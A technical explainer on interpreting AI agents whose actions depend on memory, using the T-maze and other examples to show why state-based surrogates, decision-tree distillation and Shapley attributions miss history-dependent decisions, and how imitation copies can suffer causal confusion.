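# Explaining agents whose decisions depend on memory and history

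## How an agent's past enters its decisions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information from an environment and chooses an action, which affects what it will meet next. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models that operate software are all agents. A few agents can rely on current information alone. For example, a chess program that sees the whole board loses very little by forgetting the earlier moves. Most agents need more than their current input. A robot in an office building may face a stretch of corridor that looks like a dozen others. A coding assistant that receives the latest error message has no record of the fix that failed yesterday unless some part of the system kept one. What such an agent does depends on what came before, so an explanation of its action has to include that history. Most of the vocabulary for these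 explanations comes from control theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

### Observations, histories and beliefs

An observation is what the agent receives at one step, and it may leave out part of the environment's state. The history is the sequence of all observations and actions up to the present step, ηₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). A trajectory is the record of one run, from first observation to last action. The policy, π(aₜ | ηₜ), maps a history, or a summary of it, to a probability for each possible action. A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation, oₜ.

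The standard model of a task whose true state the agent cannot see is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it using sets of states, actions and observations, plus three functions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The observation function O gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to. The reward function scores each action in each state, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for language model agents, with web pages and code output as observations and generated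 text as most of the actions.

An agent may need to respond differently to the same observation depending on its past. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. An agent starts in the bottom corner of a grid and earns a reward for reaching a cookie. An invisible force drags it down, so that nine in ten attempts to move up end in a downward move, until the agent presses a button that turns the force off. The grid looks the same whether the force is on or off. The agent should go to the button first and head for the cookie only after pressing it, so no memoryless policy can be optimal. Storing one bit, whether the force is on or off, is enough to choose correctly. The paper also cites a 1994 proof by Singh and others that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with access to the history.

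Histories grow with every step, though, and most of what they contain is useless. The belief state is a compact replacement: the probability of each possible true state, given the history. An agent can update it from the last action and the new observation alone. If b is the old belief, then after action a and observation o the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

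The update shifts the old probabilities to where the action would have taken the agent, multiplies each by the chance of getting the observation in that place, then rescales them to sum to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four cells, where cell 3 is the goal and cells 1, 2 and 4 look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west; if a wall blocks the way, the robot stays put. At the start, the robot assigns probability 0.333 to each of the three plain cells. It moves east, and before it looks, the probabilities for cells 1 to 4 are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It does not see the goal, so the probability of cell 3 drops to zero, and rescaling the rest gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After it moves east a second time and sees another plain cell, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

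After the first step, moving east again and moving west each had a 0.45 probability of reaching the goal. After the second, the probability was 0.68 for west and 0.22 for east. The agent received the same observation after both steps, so the difference comes entirely from its past.

Statisticians call a summary like this a sufficient statistic because, given the belief, nothing else in the history would help the agent locate itself or earn more reward. This holds for an ideal agent with a correct model of its environment, but real agents rarely have such a model. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) also point out in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* that the exact calculation is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous. So the belief state serves mainly as a standard for what a memory would need to contain for perfect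 play, and a particular agent's memory may contain something different.

### The T-maze

The running example is a toy problem in which an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where a signal indicates left or right. The agent walks down a corridor of identical-looking cells to the junction, where it must turn the way the signal indicated, though it can no longer see the signal.

The maze dates from 2001, when Bakker used it in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* to test whether a network could act on a clue long after seeing it. Bakker's agent walked east, then turned north or south (equivalent to left or right). Its observation was a three-digit code: 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the signal, 101 in every corridor cell, and 010 at the junction. The correct turn earned 4 and the wrong one −0.1, and either ended the run. Standing still also earned −0.1. The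 maze is still in use, and *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version with a corridor of length ten.

When the task is modelled as a POMDP, the true state consists of the reward's direction and the agent's position. In the version that Lambrechts and colleagues use, with a corridor length of 50, there are 102 such states before the run ends, but the agent has only four different observations. The current observation distinguishes the corridor from the junction, so the agent needs to remember only one bit from its past, the signal. Without that bit, it can do no better than guess at the junction, where it receives an average reward of 1.95 instead of 4.

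If the agent remembers only a fixed window of recent steps and the corridor is longer than that window, it loses the signal before needing it, which is why Bakker ruled such windows out. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network, learned the task in all ten training runs at every corridor length tested up to 50, and less reliably at longer lengths.

While the agent walks down the T-maze corridor, the bit it remembers doesn't affect its actions, because it goes forward under either signal. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates what the current action requires from what memory must hold for later. In one of its tasks, a simulated robot sees one cue for how to grasp an object and another for where to place it, then has to wait. Waiting requires no information about either cue, but the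 robot's memory must hold two bits during the wait, one after the grasp and none after the placement. An observer who watched only the waiting, or only the walking in the T-maze, would see no sign that the agent had memory, and a copy without memory would act the same way at every corridor step.

### Three places that hold the past

An agent's memory state is whatever it carries from one step to the next. In current agents it takes three main forms, which differ considerably in how far an outsider can read or tamper with them.

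A recurrent neural network squeezes the past into a list of numbers of fixed length, the hidden vector. At each step it combines the old vector with the new input:

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The input xₜ contains the last action and the new observation, and u is a function that the network learned in training. A second function computes the output from hₜ. In the T-maze, the signal changes the vector in one of two ways at the first step. The network then applies the same update function in every corridor cell, and the "left" and "right" vectors must stay distinguishable until the agent reaches the junction. LSTM networks have memory cells for this purpose, with learned gates that control what enters a cell, what leaves it and when it resets.

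Anyone who runs the network can read every number in the hidden vector, but the numbers have no labels, and one fact may be spread over many of them. Changing the vector is just as easy. An experimenter can stop the agent halfway down the corridor, replace its hidden vector with one saved from a run with the opposite signal, and see whether it now turns the other way. An arbitrary edit is riskier because it may produce a vector that the network would never reach by itself, and the agent's behaviour afterwards may reveal little about how it normally works.

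Reading only part of an agent's memory can also mislead. Li and colleagues measured the memory of one recurrent network through a simplified, discretised readout and found 1.06 bits in a task that requires two, because the rest of the vector carried history that the readout missed. They also warn that a robot can store information in its own pose by leaning toward the side it will need later. Part of the memory is then outside the network, which receives it back as an observation.

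A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps the past in separate pieces. It processes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words in a chat, encoded observations and actions in a game), and the stretch it can take in at once is its context window. For every token, each layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, and saves them. When the next token arrives, the layer compares it with all the saved keys and takes an average of the values, weighted toward the best matches. This is attention. The saved vectors form the key-value cache, and updating it means adding a row:

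Kₜ = [Kₜ₋₁ ; kₜ],  Vₜ = [Vₜ₋₁ ; vₜ]

Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a transformer is a recurrent network whose state grows with each token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) likewise describes the whole model as a function that takes the old cache and a new token and returns a new cache and an output. The likeness is real, but one difference matters more for explanation. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) explains that later tokens never alter the cache rows of earlier ones. When a transformer reaches the junction in the maze, it therefore still has the original row for the signal, whereas a recurrent network has rewritten its whole memory at every corridor cell.

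That holds as long as nothing discards the row. If the cache has a size limit, some rule must determine which rows to drop, and therefore what the agent can still use. A rule that always drops the oldest row loses the T-maze signal, as Bakker's fixed window would. Another common rule keeps the first few rows along with the recent ones, and would keep the signal only because it happens to come early. Oren and colleagues tried dropping whichever row received the least attention. On ordinary text prediction, models with one eighth of the cache came within 0.4 points of their full-cache perplexity, a measure of prediction error. To answer questions about long documents, where a specific detail may lie far back, they needed half the cache.

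The context is mostly text, so an outsider with a log can read it. The keys and values are as opaque as a hidden vector, and only someone who runs the model can access them. An experimenter can change either between steps, with different results. Changing the signal in the text and rerunning the model produces new rows of keys and values from that point on. Changing only the signal's own row leaves the later rows as they were, and those may already contain information drawn from the signal through attention, so if the agent still turns the same way, that does not prove the signal was irrelevant.

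The last form of memory lies outside the network. Language model agents usually run inside a scaffold, the software that stores memories, calls tools and assembles the text the model sees. The scaffold can keep an external store: files, a database, or a searchable collection of past messages. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the cycle as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

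Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Mₜ is the store. R reads from it, usually retrieving a small part relevant to the current input xₜ, and the policy chooses an action based on the input, the retrieved part and the agent's goals gₜ. U then updates the store using the input, the action, the environment's response oₜ and any reward rₜ. It may add an entry, or merge, summarise or delete old ones. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides updating into forming new memories and reworking existing ones, and notes that an agent need not do either at every step. Some systems read from the store only once, at the start of a task.

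*Memory tool*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, describes a concrete example in which a Claude model's memory is a directory of files. The model uses "view" to list files or read one, "create" to make a new file, "insert" to add text at a given line, and "str_replace" to replace one passage with another. The "delete" command removes a file or a whole directory, and "rename" moves one. The model only requests these operations. The customer's application carries them out and returns the result, along with any error. The interface also adds a standing instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else, with a warning that the context window may reset at any moment.

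In the T-maze, the agent starts by creating a file that records the signal as "left". Somewhere in the corridor the context resets, and the whole conversation so far disappears. At the junction the agent views the directory, opens the file and turns left. This form of memory is by far the easiest of the three to inspect, because it is a sentence in plain language and the application can log each command. It is also the easiest to change. An experimenter can replace "left" with "right" while the agent is in the corridor and see which way it turns. The edit has to come before the agent opens the file, because opening it puts a copy of the note in the context, and later edits to the file don't change that copy.

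Because the store is easy to read, it is also easy to over-trust. It contains what was written down, which may differ from what happened. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they gave their grid agent one bit of memory that it could write to freely. The agent could record that the force was off before it had pressed the button, and would then act on an event that had never happened. They got better results with a memory that could save only observations the agent had actually received. In language agents, the more common danger is probably losing information. Du describes an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and periodically condenses its older history. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive one round of summarising and be gone by the third. Du's example is an illustration, not an experiment, but Du says it mirrors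 problems people have reported with deployed assistants.

The explanation for an agent's mistake also depends on whether the scaffold or the model decides what to keep. Du distinguishes fixed rules in the scaffold, such as "summarise every so many turns", from models that choose when to write and from models trained to make that choice well. If a rule discarded the crucial instruction, the explanation is in the scaffold's code. If the model discarded it, the deletion was itself a decision based on history and also needs explaining.

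### What an explanation can offer

Someone who asks why the agent turned left at the junction might receive any of three quite different kinds of answer, and research papers do not always make clear which kind they provide.

One kind of explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that is trained to reproduce the agent's choices and that people can read in the agent's place. For the T-maze, a good surrogate fits in a sentence or two. It enters memory node L after a left signal and node R after a right signal. In either node it walks forward, then turns at the junction in the direction the node indicates. This surrogate is a finite-state controller, a policy with a finite set of memory nodes, a rule for acting in each node and a rule for moving between them. Later sections describe how researchers extract such controllers from trained networks. A surrogate is useful for predicting what the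 agent will do next, but it may reach the same choices by a different process and choose differently from the agent in situations its training data did not cover.

Another kind of explanation lists the past items that mattered. An attribution scores each part of the input or history by its contribution to the action. In the T-maze, the signal at the first step should get nearly all the credit for the turn, and the corridor cells almost none. For a language agent, the list might include one file and one earlier message. Someone investigating a single bad decision usually wants this kind of list. It doesn't show how an item reached the decision, such as through the context or a note in a file, so it gives little guidance on where to intervene.

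The remaining possibility is to explain what the memory state represents, such as a pattern in the hidden vector that means "left". In a rather abstract example, Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the T-maze to estimate future reward, then measured how much information the hidden vectors contained about the correct belief state. With a corridor length of 50, the belief state carries at most 6.67 bits. The networks that played optimally reached about 6.5, far more than the one bit needed for the turn. This is probably because future reward depends on the remaining distance as well as the signal, so training pushed the networks to track their position too.

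An account like that can show that a fact is present in memory without showing that the agent uses it. In a further test, Lambrechts and colleagues added quantities to the maze that drifted at random and were unrelated to the reward. As training went on, the hidden vectors held less and less information about these quantities. But with four of them, the fully trained network's vectors still held more information about the quantities than about the maze.

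## Why explanations based on the current state fail

Many established methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents treat an action as a function of the current state. That assumption is reasonable for a chess program, but not for the agent in the T-maze. Two of these methods each make the assumption at a specific step. One copies the agent into a decision tree, and the other divides the credit for an action among the features of the state.

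### Copying an agent into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, that ends in an action. The simplest way to build one is to record the agent and train the tree to predict its action from the current state. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that this can fail even when the agent has no memory. One mistake can lead to states the agent never visited, where the tree has no training data and makes more mistakes. If the tree errs with probability ε on the agent's own states, the gap between its performance and the agent's over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε.

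Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the agent and record each state with the action it took.
2. Train a copy on these records.
3. Run the copy, and label every state it reaches with the action the agent would have taken there.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, train a new copy on all of them, and return to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the copy that performs best in validation.

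The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error on the pooled records and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost. u is small if the agent can recover quickly from a mistake, but it can be as large as T if a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, in which case the guarantee is no better than before.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address those costly mistakes with a method called VIPER. It uses the agent's estimates of future reward: Q(s, a) is the total expected after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the total expected if the agent follows its own policy. VIPER gives each state the weight

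V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the cost of the worst available action. In each round it resamples the pooled records in proportion to this weight, then trains a tree on the sample. States where any action will do almost drop out, and the tree spends its tests on the states that matter.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a constructed task. One copy of the agent differs from it only at the decisive step and earns nothing, while another differs at almost every step and earns nearly the full reward. Judged by agreement alone, the first copy ranks higher. On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that played perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but finds that they still do not offer the best trade-off between size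 and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that some agents don't fit into a tree at all, and that the policies extracted from them play badly.

A tree can also have faults that the original network lacks. Bastani and colleagues used a logic solver to check a 31-node tree that had played a simplified Pong perfectly in tests. The solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position.

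Both methods label each record by pairing the current state with the agent's action in it, so the agent must have a single action for each state. In Pong, the researchers ensured this by hand. A single image shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so they gave the tree velocities and the paddle's acceleration and jerk. They computed these values in advance from recent history and added them to the state.

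Later users have been less careful about the condition. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use DAgger to distil an agent into a decision tree, then give a language model the tests that led to an action and have it write the explanation. They present the method as suitable for any policy, though their formal setup assumes that the agent observes the full state. One of their test tasks, a simulated search-and-rescue mission, is only partially observable. In their illustration, an engineer in a given position steps east under either of two behaviours, clearing rubble on sight or exploring every room first, and its next action depends on which behaviour it is following. The method works here because the two behaviours have separate decision paths. In ambiguous states under the exploring behaviour, the language model predicted the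 next action correctly in 90% of 20 cases when given the path, compared with 30% when given no information about behaviour. But if an agent switched behaviours because of something it saw ten steps earlier, its records would mix the two, and a tree that receives only the current observation could not separate them.

### Dividing credit among state features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the players. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a vote needs a majority. Let the parties join in a random order, and credit each with the average change in the result when it joins. Any two parties make a majority and no single party does, so each gets a third, including the party with two seats. In general, player i receives

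φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of players, the sum runs over every group C without player i, and v(C) is the result that group C achieves. The shares always add up to the difference between the result with all players and the result with none.

In Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the players are the features of a state and the result is the probability of an action. This requires a rule for how the agent would act if it knew only some of the features. Their rule finds all the states that share the visible values and averages the agent's action probabilities over them, weighted by how often the agent visits each:

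v(C) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | visible features) π(s′, a)

One example is a car that meets two road signs equally often. One sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the other points left and gives 2 miles. The car always turns the way the sign points. With no features visible, the probability of turning right is 0.5. At the first sign, seeing either the arrow or the distance raises it to 1, so the two features share the increase and each gets a credit of 0.25. A car that reads only the arrows would produce the same credits, because the distance identifies the sign just as well. The credits therefore measure how informative a feature is about the action, even if the agent never uses that feature.

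The use of π(s′, a) assumes that the agent's decisions depend only on the current state, because π(s′, a) has to be a single probability for each state and action. An agent with memory may have several probabilities of taking the same action given the same observation, depending on its history.

### The best a memoryless surrogate can do

Some of this failure is measurable in advance. A memoryless surrogate is a copy that receives only the current observation, and its fidelity is the share of decisions on which it agrees with the agent. Let P(o) be the share of the agent's steps at which it receives observation o, and P(a | o) the share of those steps at which it takes action a. If the surrogate always answers o with action a, it agrees on a share P(a | o) of those steps. Choosing at random among several actions only averages their shares, so it can't beat the most common action. The highest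 possible fidelity is therefore

F* = Σₒ P(o) maxₐ P(a | o)

A deeper tree or more data cannot raise it.

A similar limit holds for surrogates that output probabilities. The usual measure of their error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The agent acts with probability P(a | o, m), where m is its memory state, and the surrogate with probability q(a | o). For any single decision,

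log [P(a | o, m) ÷ q(a | o)] = log [P(a | o, m) ÷ P(a | o)] + log [P(a | o) ÷ q(a | o)]

When both sides are averaged over all the agent's steps, the left side becomes the surrogate's mean KL divergence from the agent. The first term on the right becomes the conditional mutual information I(A; M | O), which measures how much information the memory M adds about the action A once the observation O is known. This term does not contain q, so the choice of surrogate does not affect it. The last term is also an average KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero when q(a | o) equals P(a | o). The smallest possible loss is therefore I(A; M | O).

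Take a T-maze run with ten decisions, nine steps forward and one turn, and equally likely signals. The best surrogate matches all nine forward steps. At the junction the agent turns left in half the runs and right in the other half, so any fixed answer is correct half the time:

F* = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

The memory provides no information about the forward steps and one bit about the turn, so ignoring it loses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bit per step. The surrogate has learned nothing about the turn, which is the only decision that matters, yet its 95% fidelity would probably satisfy most readers.

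Lengthening the corridor improves the score further, but the surrogate still turns correctly only half the time. With T decisions, the best fidelity is 1 − 1/(2T) and the loss is 1/T bits per step. At 1,000 decisions, that is 99.95% and 0.001 bits. The loss per run is always one bit, so for tasks like this, a total per run or a separate score for each type of decision is far more informative than an average over steps.

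VIPER's weights would reveal the problem but not solve it. With Bakker's rewards and no discounting, the worst action lowers the total reward by 4.1 at the junction and by 0.1 anywhere else. The junction would make up 4.1 of a total weight of 5, or 82% of the resampled records. Half of the junction records would be labeled "left" and half "right", all with the same input, so agreement on the resampled data would be at most 59%. That is low enough to suggest a failure, but the tree would still turn correctly only half the time.

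The Shapley calculation has the same limit. Beechey and colleagues prove that their averaging rule gives the closest possible match to the agent, in mean squared error, among all policies that use only the visible features. Applied to the observation alone, the rule produces a memoryless surrogate. In a run where the agent turns left, the agent with its memory does so at the junction with probability 1. The probability of "left" across all steps is 0.05, so the explanation has to account for a difference of 0.95. Knowing that the agent is at the junction raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.5. The observation therefore accounts for 0.45, and the remaining 0.5 cannot be attributed to any available feature.

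The ceiling is harmless when the memory adds no information about the action beyond what the observation gives, so that I(A; M | O) is zero. A later section describes Atari agents for which researchers found this to be roughly true. Giving the surrogate a window of recent steps also raises the ceiling, but it creates problems that the next section covers.

### Counting the memory as part of the state

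One could instead define the state as the observation together with the agent's memory. This definition makes the agent's action probabilities fixed again, so DAgger has consistent labels to copy and the Shapley formula has a single π for each state.

State-based explanations work well when the memory is readable. Beechey and colleagues apply their method to a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with a secret code of two letters, each A or B. The state is the whole board, including past guesses and the clues given in response. In one game the code is AB and the agent first guesses AA. The clue that one letter is in the right position gets most of the credit for the agent's next guess, BA. A state-based method can explain this decision by an earlier event because the board records the game's history.

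A tree trained on a recurrent network's hidden vector, however, will contain tests such as "is number 37 above 0.2?". A reader who follows these tests from top to bottom learns nothing about signals or mazes, so the tree may fail as an explanation even with perfect fidelity.

A less visible defect of Shapley values over a hidden vector is that the credit given to memory depends on how many numbers store it, even when the agent's behavior is the same. In the example of the left turn at the junction, suppose the memory is a single feature with the value "left". Knowing only the memory gives a probability of 0.1 for turning left, since one step in ten is a turn. Knowing only the observation gives 0.5, and knowing both gives 1. The formula then assigns 0.675 to the observation and 0.275 to the memory, which add up to the full 0.95. Real hidden vectors are messier, but if the network stored exact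 copies of the same bit in 100 of its numbers, the agent would behave exactly as before, while the memory's total credit would fall to about 0.054, or roughly 0.0005 for each number. This is because in nearly every random order, one of the copies is added before the observation, when the bit changes the probability only slightly, and the copies added later contribute nothing.

Another way to fill in hidden features is to draw their values from other moments, regardless of the visible features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the widely used SHAP software works this way, and that earlier studies of reinforcement learning agents applied it directly, implicitly treating the features as independent. For an agent with memory, this produces combinations that never occur, such as the junction paired with a hidden vector from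 the first step, or a vector built half from a "left" run and half from a "right" one. As with any arbitrary edit to the vector, the agent's response reveals little about how it normally decides.

Computation time is another obstacle, though probably a more tractable one. For n features, an exact calculation takes time proportional to 2ⁿ times the number of states, and 100 memory features alone form about 10³⁰ groups. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) avoid enumerating these groups by training one network to predict the agent's action probabilities from partly masked states and another to predict the Shapley values themselves. The first network can learn only the average over states that look alike after masking. If its input never includes the memory, it will learn P(a | o), the same memoryless average as before.

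### Hiding what the agent already knows

Shapley values depend on comparing what the agent does with and without a feature. For a memoryless agent, hiding a feature has a clear meaning, because the agent has no other access to it. An agent with memory may have received the same information earlier.

In the T-maze, the agent sees the signal only at the first step, where the signal's direction does not affect its action. The direction does affect which way the agent turns at the junction, but by then the signal is no longer in the observation, so an attribution method cannot test its effect by hiding it. A method that explains each action from the current observation alone will therefore never attribute the turn to the signal's direction.

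Tasks in which the information stays visible have the opposite problem. The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues includes a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger, whose location is vital to the taxi's performance. Their local calculation hides the location only in the state being explained, and the taxi observes everything in all other states. This isolates the feature's effect for the agents they studied. But a taxi with memory would have noted the passenger's location at the start and would probably keep driving there, so the same test could give a vital feature a score near zero.

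One could instead hide the feature for the whole run, as the 2023 paper's global version does. In the T-maze, this would correctly show that the signal matters, but it measures the signal's value over the whole run and cannot show at which step the agent used it. In richer tasks, an agent that never received the feature may also take another route and never face the decision that needed explaining.

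The remaining option is to erase the information from the agent's memory just before the decision. This comes closest to answering a question about a single action, but the investigator must know where in the memory the information is. That is difficult even when the memory is readable text, because the agent's own reply may still contain a customer's request after the investigator deletes the original.

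### A test on language model agents

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) set out to compare attribution for ordinary predictions with diagnosis of agents' complete runs in *From Features to Actions*. For the predictions, they trained two classifiers to separate IT job advertisements from others, then checked whether the ranking of important words stayed stable under small changes to the input. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

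The agent logs came from 50 airline customer-service tasks, run with OpenAI's o4-mini, and 33 web-research tasks, run with GPT-4.1. GPT-5 read each log without being told the outcome and marked whether the agent had violated each of six criteria, such as choosing suitable tools, recovering from errors and keeping a consistent picture of the task's state. Inconsistent state tracking stood out in the airline tasks, where GPT-5 flagged it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs flagged for this succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the other runs. The paper's headline figure, a 49% reduction in success, is this drop of 36 percentage points expressed in relative terms.

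To try to connect the two halves, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to the model. Alignment with the user's intent ranked first, at 0.473, followed by state tracking at 0.422 and correct tool use at 0.415. They conclude that attribution can summarise what tends to accompany failure across many runs but can't locate what went wrong in a single run.

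The conclusion is plausible, and the arguments above support it, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Chaduvula and colleagues used SHAP to explain a regression on the judge's marks. They never applied it to the agent's own choices at individual steps, so they did not test the method directly. Any method would have difficulty locating an error from six marks that contain no information about order or time. The researchers do say that a fair test would need the actions available at each step, the memory and retrieved evidence behind the choice, and some way to combine the steps into an account of the run.

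The results are also less reliable than the headline figures imply. The airline percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper's summary of the same runs lists 22 and 28. On the first count, only 16 runs had the state-tracking flag, and 6 of those succeeded. The web tasks produced two successes, too few for a useful comparison. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful airline runs than in failed ones. The researchers suggest this may reflect minor errors that agents can recover from.

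The study acknowledges that a language model's marks are partly subjective and that the results are correlations. A flag for inconsistent state tracking can point an engineer to a run worth reading, but it does not identify the outdated fact or show how the agent came to rely on it. The study also did not rerun any task with the outdated fact corrected, which would have tested whether the inconsistency caused the failure.

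## Why copying an agent from its recorded history can mislead

A surrogate that receives the history can reach higher fidelity than a memoryless one. But the history also gives the surrogate many more ways to predict the agent's actions, and some of them have nothing to do with how the agent chooses.

Most of the evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, either a person or another program. Imitation learning researchers want a copy that performs well, while people explaining an agent want a copy that acts as the agent does, including its faults. But both groups usually train the copy on recorded histories, and a low error on those histories can mislead them.

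### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of two models trained to imitate a driver from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake in response to the light, which comes on only after the brake is pressed.

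This is called causal confusion, where the copy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions in the recordings but does not cause them. The mistake would do little harm in ordinary prediction, because the light and the braking also occur together in the test data. But once the copy is driving, its own actions determine what it sees next, and the association no longer holds.

Histories are full of such cues, because past actions leave traces in later observations. De Haan and colleagues trained copies of an expert with and without its previous action in the input, in several standard control tasks and video games. All the copies reached near-zero error on recordings held back from training. Those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the copy given the previous action had lower error on the held-out recordings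 but scored lower in the game.

They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game GTA V. A copy that received the car's past positions predicted the held-out recordings better than one that did not. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread in both).

### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, study what they consider the most frequent form of causal confusion. A car waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green, so its recorded actions are a run of "brake" followed by a run of "throttle". A copy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the switch, so its fidelity on a recording of 100 decisions is 99%. The input need not include the actions, since two successive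 camera frames are enough to tell whether the car was braking. When this copy drives, it starts at the red light with the brake on and keeps braking, so the car never moves.

The traffic light is visible the whole time. A copy given only the current image would have had to use it, but the history allowed an easier rule that was almost as accurate. Wen and colleagues expect this problem whenever successive actions are strongly correlated and the history reveals the previous action.

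They tested for it on six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including a hopping leg, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The copies received joint positions from the last two time steps but no velocities. For each robot, they collected runs by the expert and by the copy, then trained a small network on each set to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. If a copy repeats itself more than the expert does, its actions should be easier to predict.

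The copies were easier to predict than the expert for all six robots. On the hopper, the mean squared prediction error was 0.0011 for the copy and 0.0086 for the expert. The expert's error ranged from about three times the copy's on the half-cheetah, a running robot, to nearly forty times on the humanoid. Copies with larger gaps tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some half-cheetah copies never started to move.

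Removing the history would not have solved the problem. On five of the six robots, copies given two observations earned more reward than copies given one, though most of those given two still fell far short of the expert.

Wen and colleagues instead tried to remove the shortcut during training. An encoder E turns the history into a set of features eₜ, and a decoder F chooses the action from them. A third network, the adversary D, tries to recover the previous action from the features, and the encoder learns to make it fail. Removing all trace of the previous action would go too far, because successive actions are alike and the decoder needs what they have in common. The adversary therefore also receives the correct current action, aₜ. The encoder gains nothing by hiding what aₜ already gives away, so it removes only the rest. The full objective is

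min over E, F; max over D:  𝔼[L(F(eₜ), aₜ)] + λ KL(p(eₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α L(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

L is a prediction error, such as the squared difference. The first term is the copy's error on the current action. The second term limits how much information the features can carry, by drawing them from a distribution with mean μₜ and penalising that distribution's distance from pure noise. The last term is the adversary's error with a minus sign, so D is trained to reduce that error while E is trained to increase it. The weights λ and α set the balance among the three terms.

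The method raised the hopper's reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert, and the walker's from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The humanoid reached only 671, compared with the expert's 4,963, and the researchers say that gains on tasks with camera images were not yet significant.

On the hopper, choosing between two surrogates by their error on held-out recordings would have meant picking the worse one. A version with the adversary but without the noise term had about ten times the plain copy's error (0.0095 against 0.0009), yet it scored 683 and the plain copy scored 293.

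Training that discourages a copy from relying on the agent's last action could improve the copy's reward but make it a less faithful account of the agent. The agent may really depend on that action, for instance to finish a manoeuvre it has begun.

### Too much of the past, or too little

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, ran a similar test on newer robot policies and found the opposite fault in some of them. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, and computed

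predictability ratio = error on the expert's runs ÷ error on the copy's runs

A ratio above 1 means that the copy's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues had found. On three simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained by ordinary regression had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a sequence of actions, had ratios far below 1. By this measure, their successive actions were roughly 10 to 100 times less tightly linked than the expert's.

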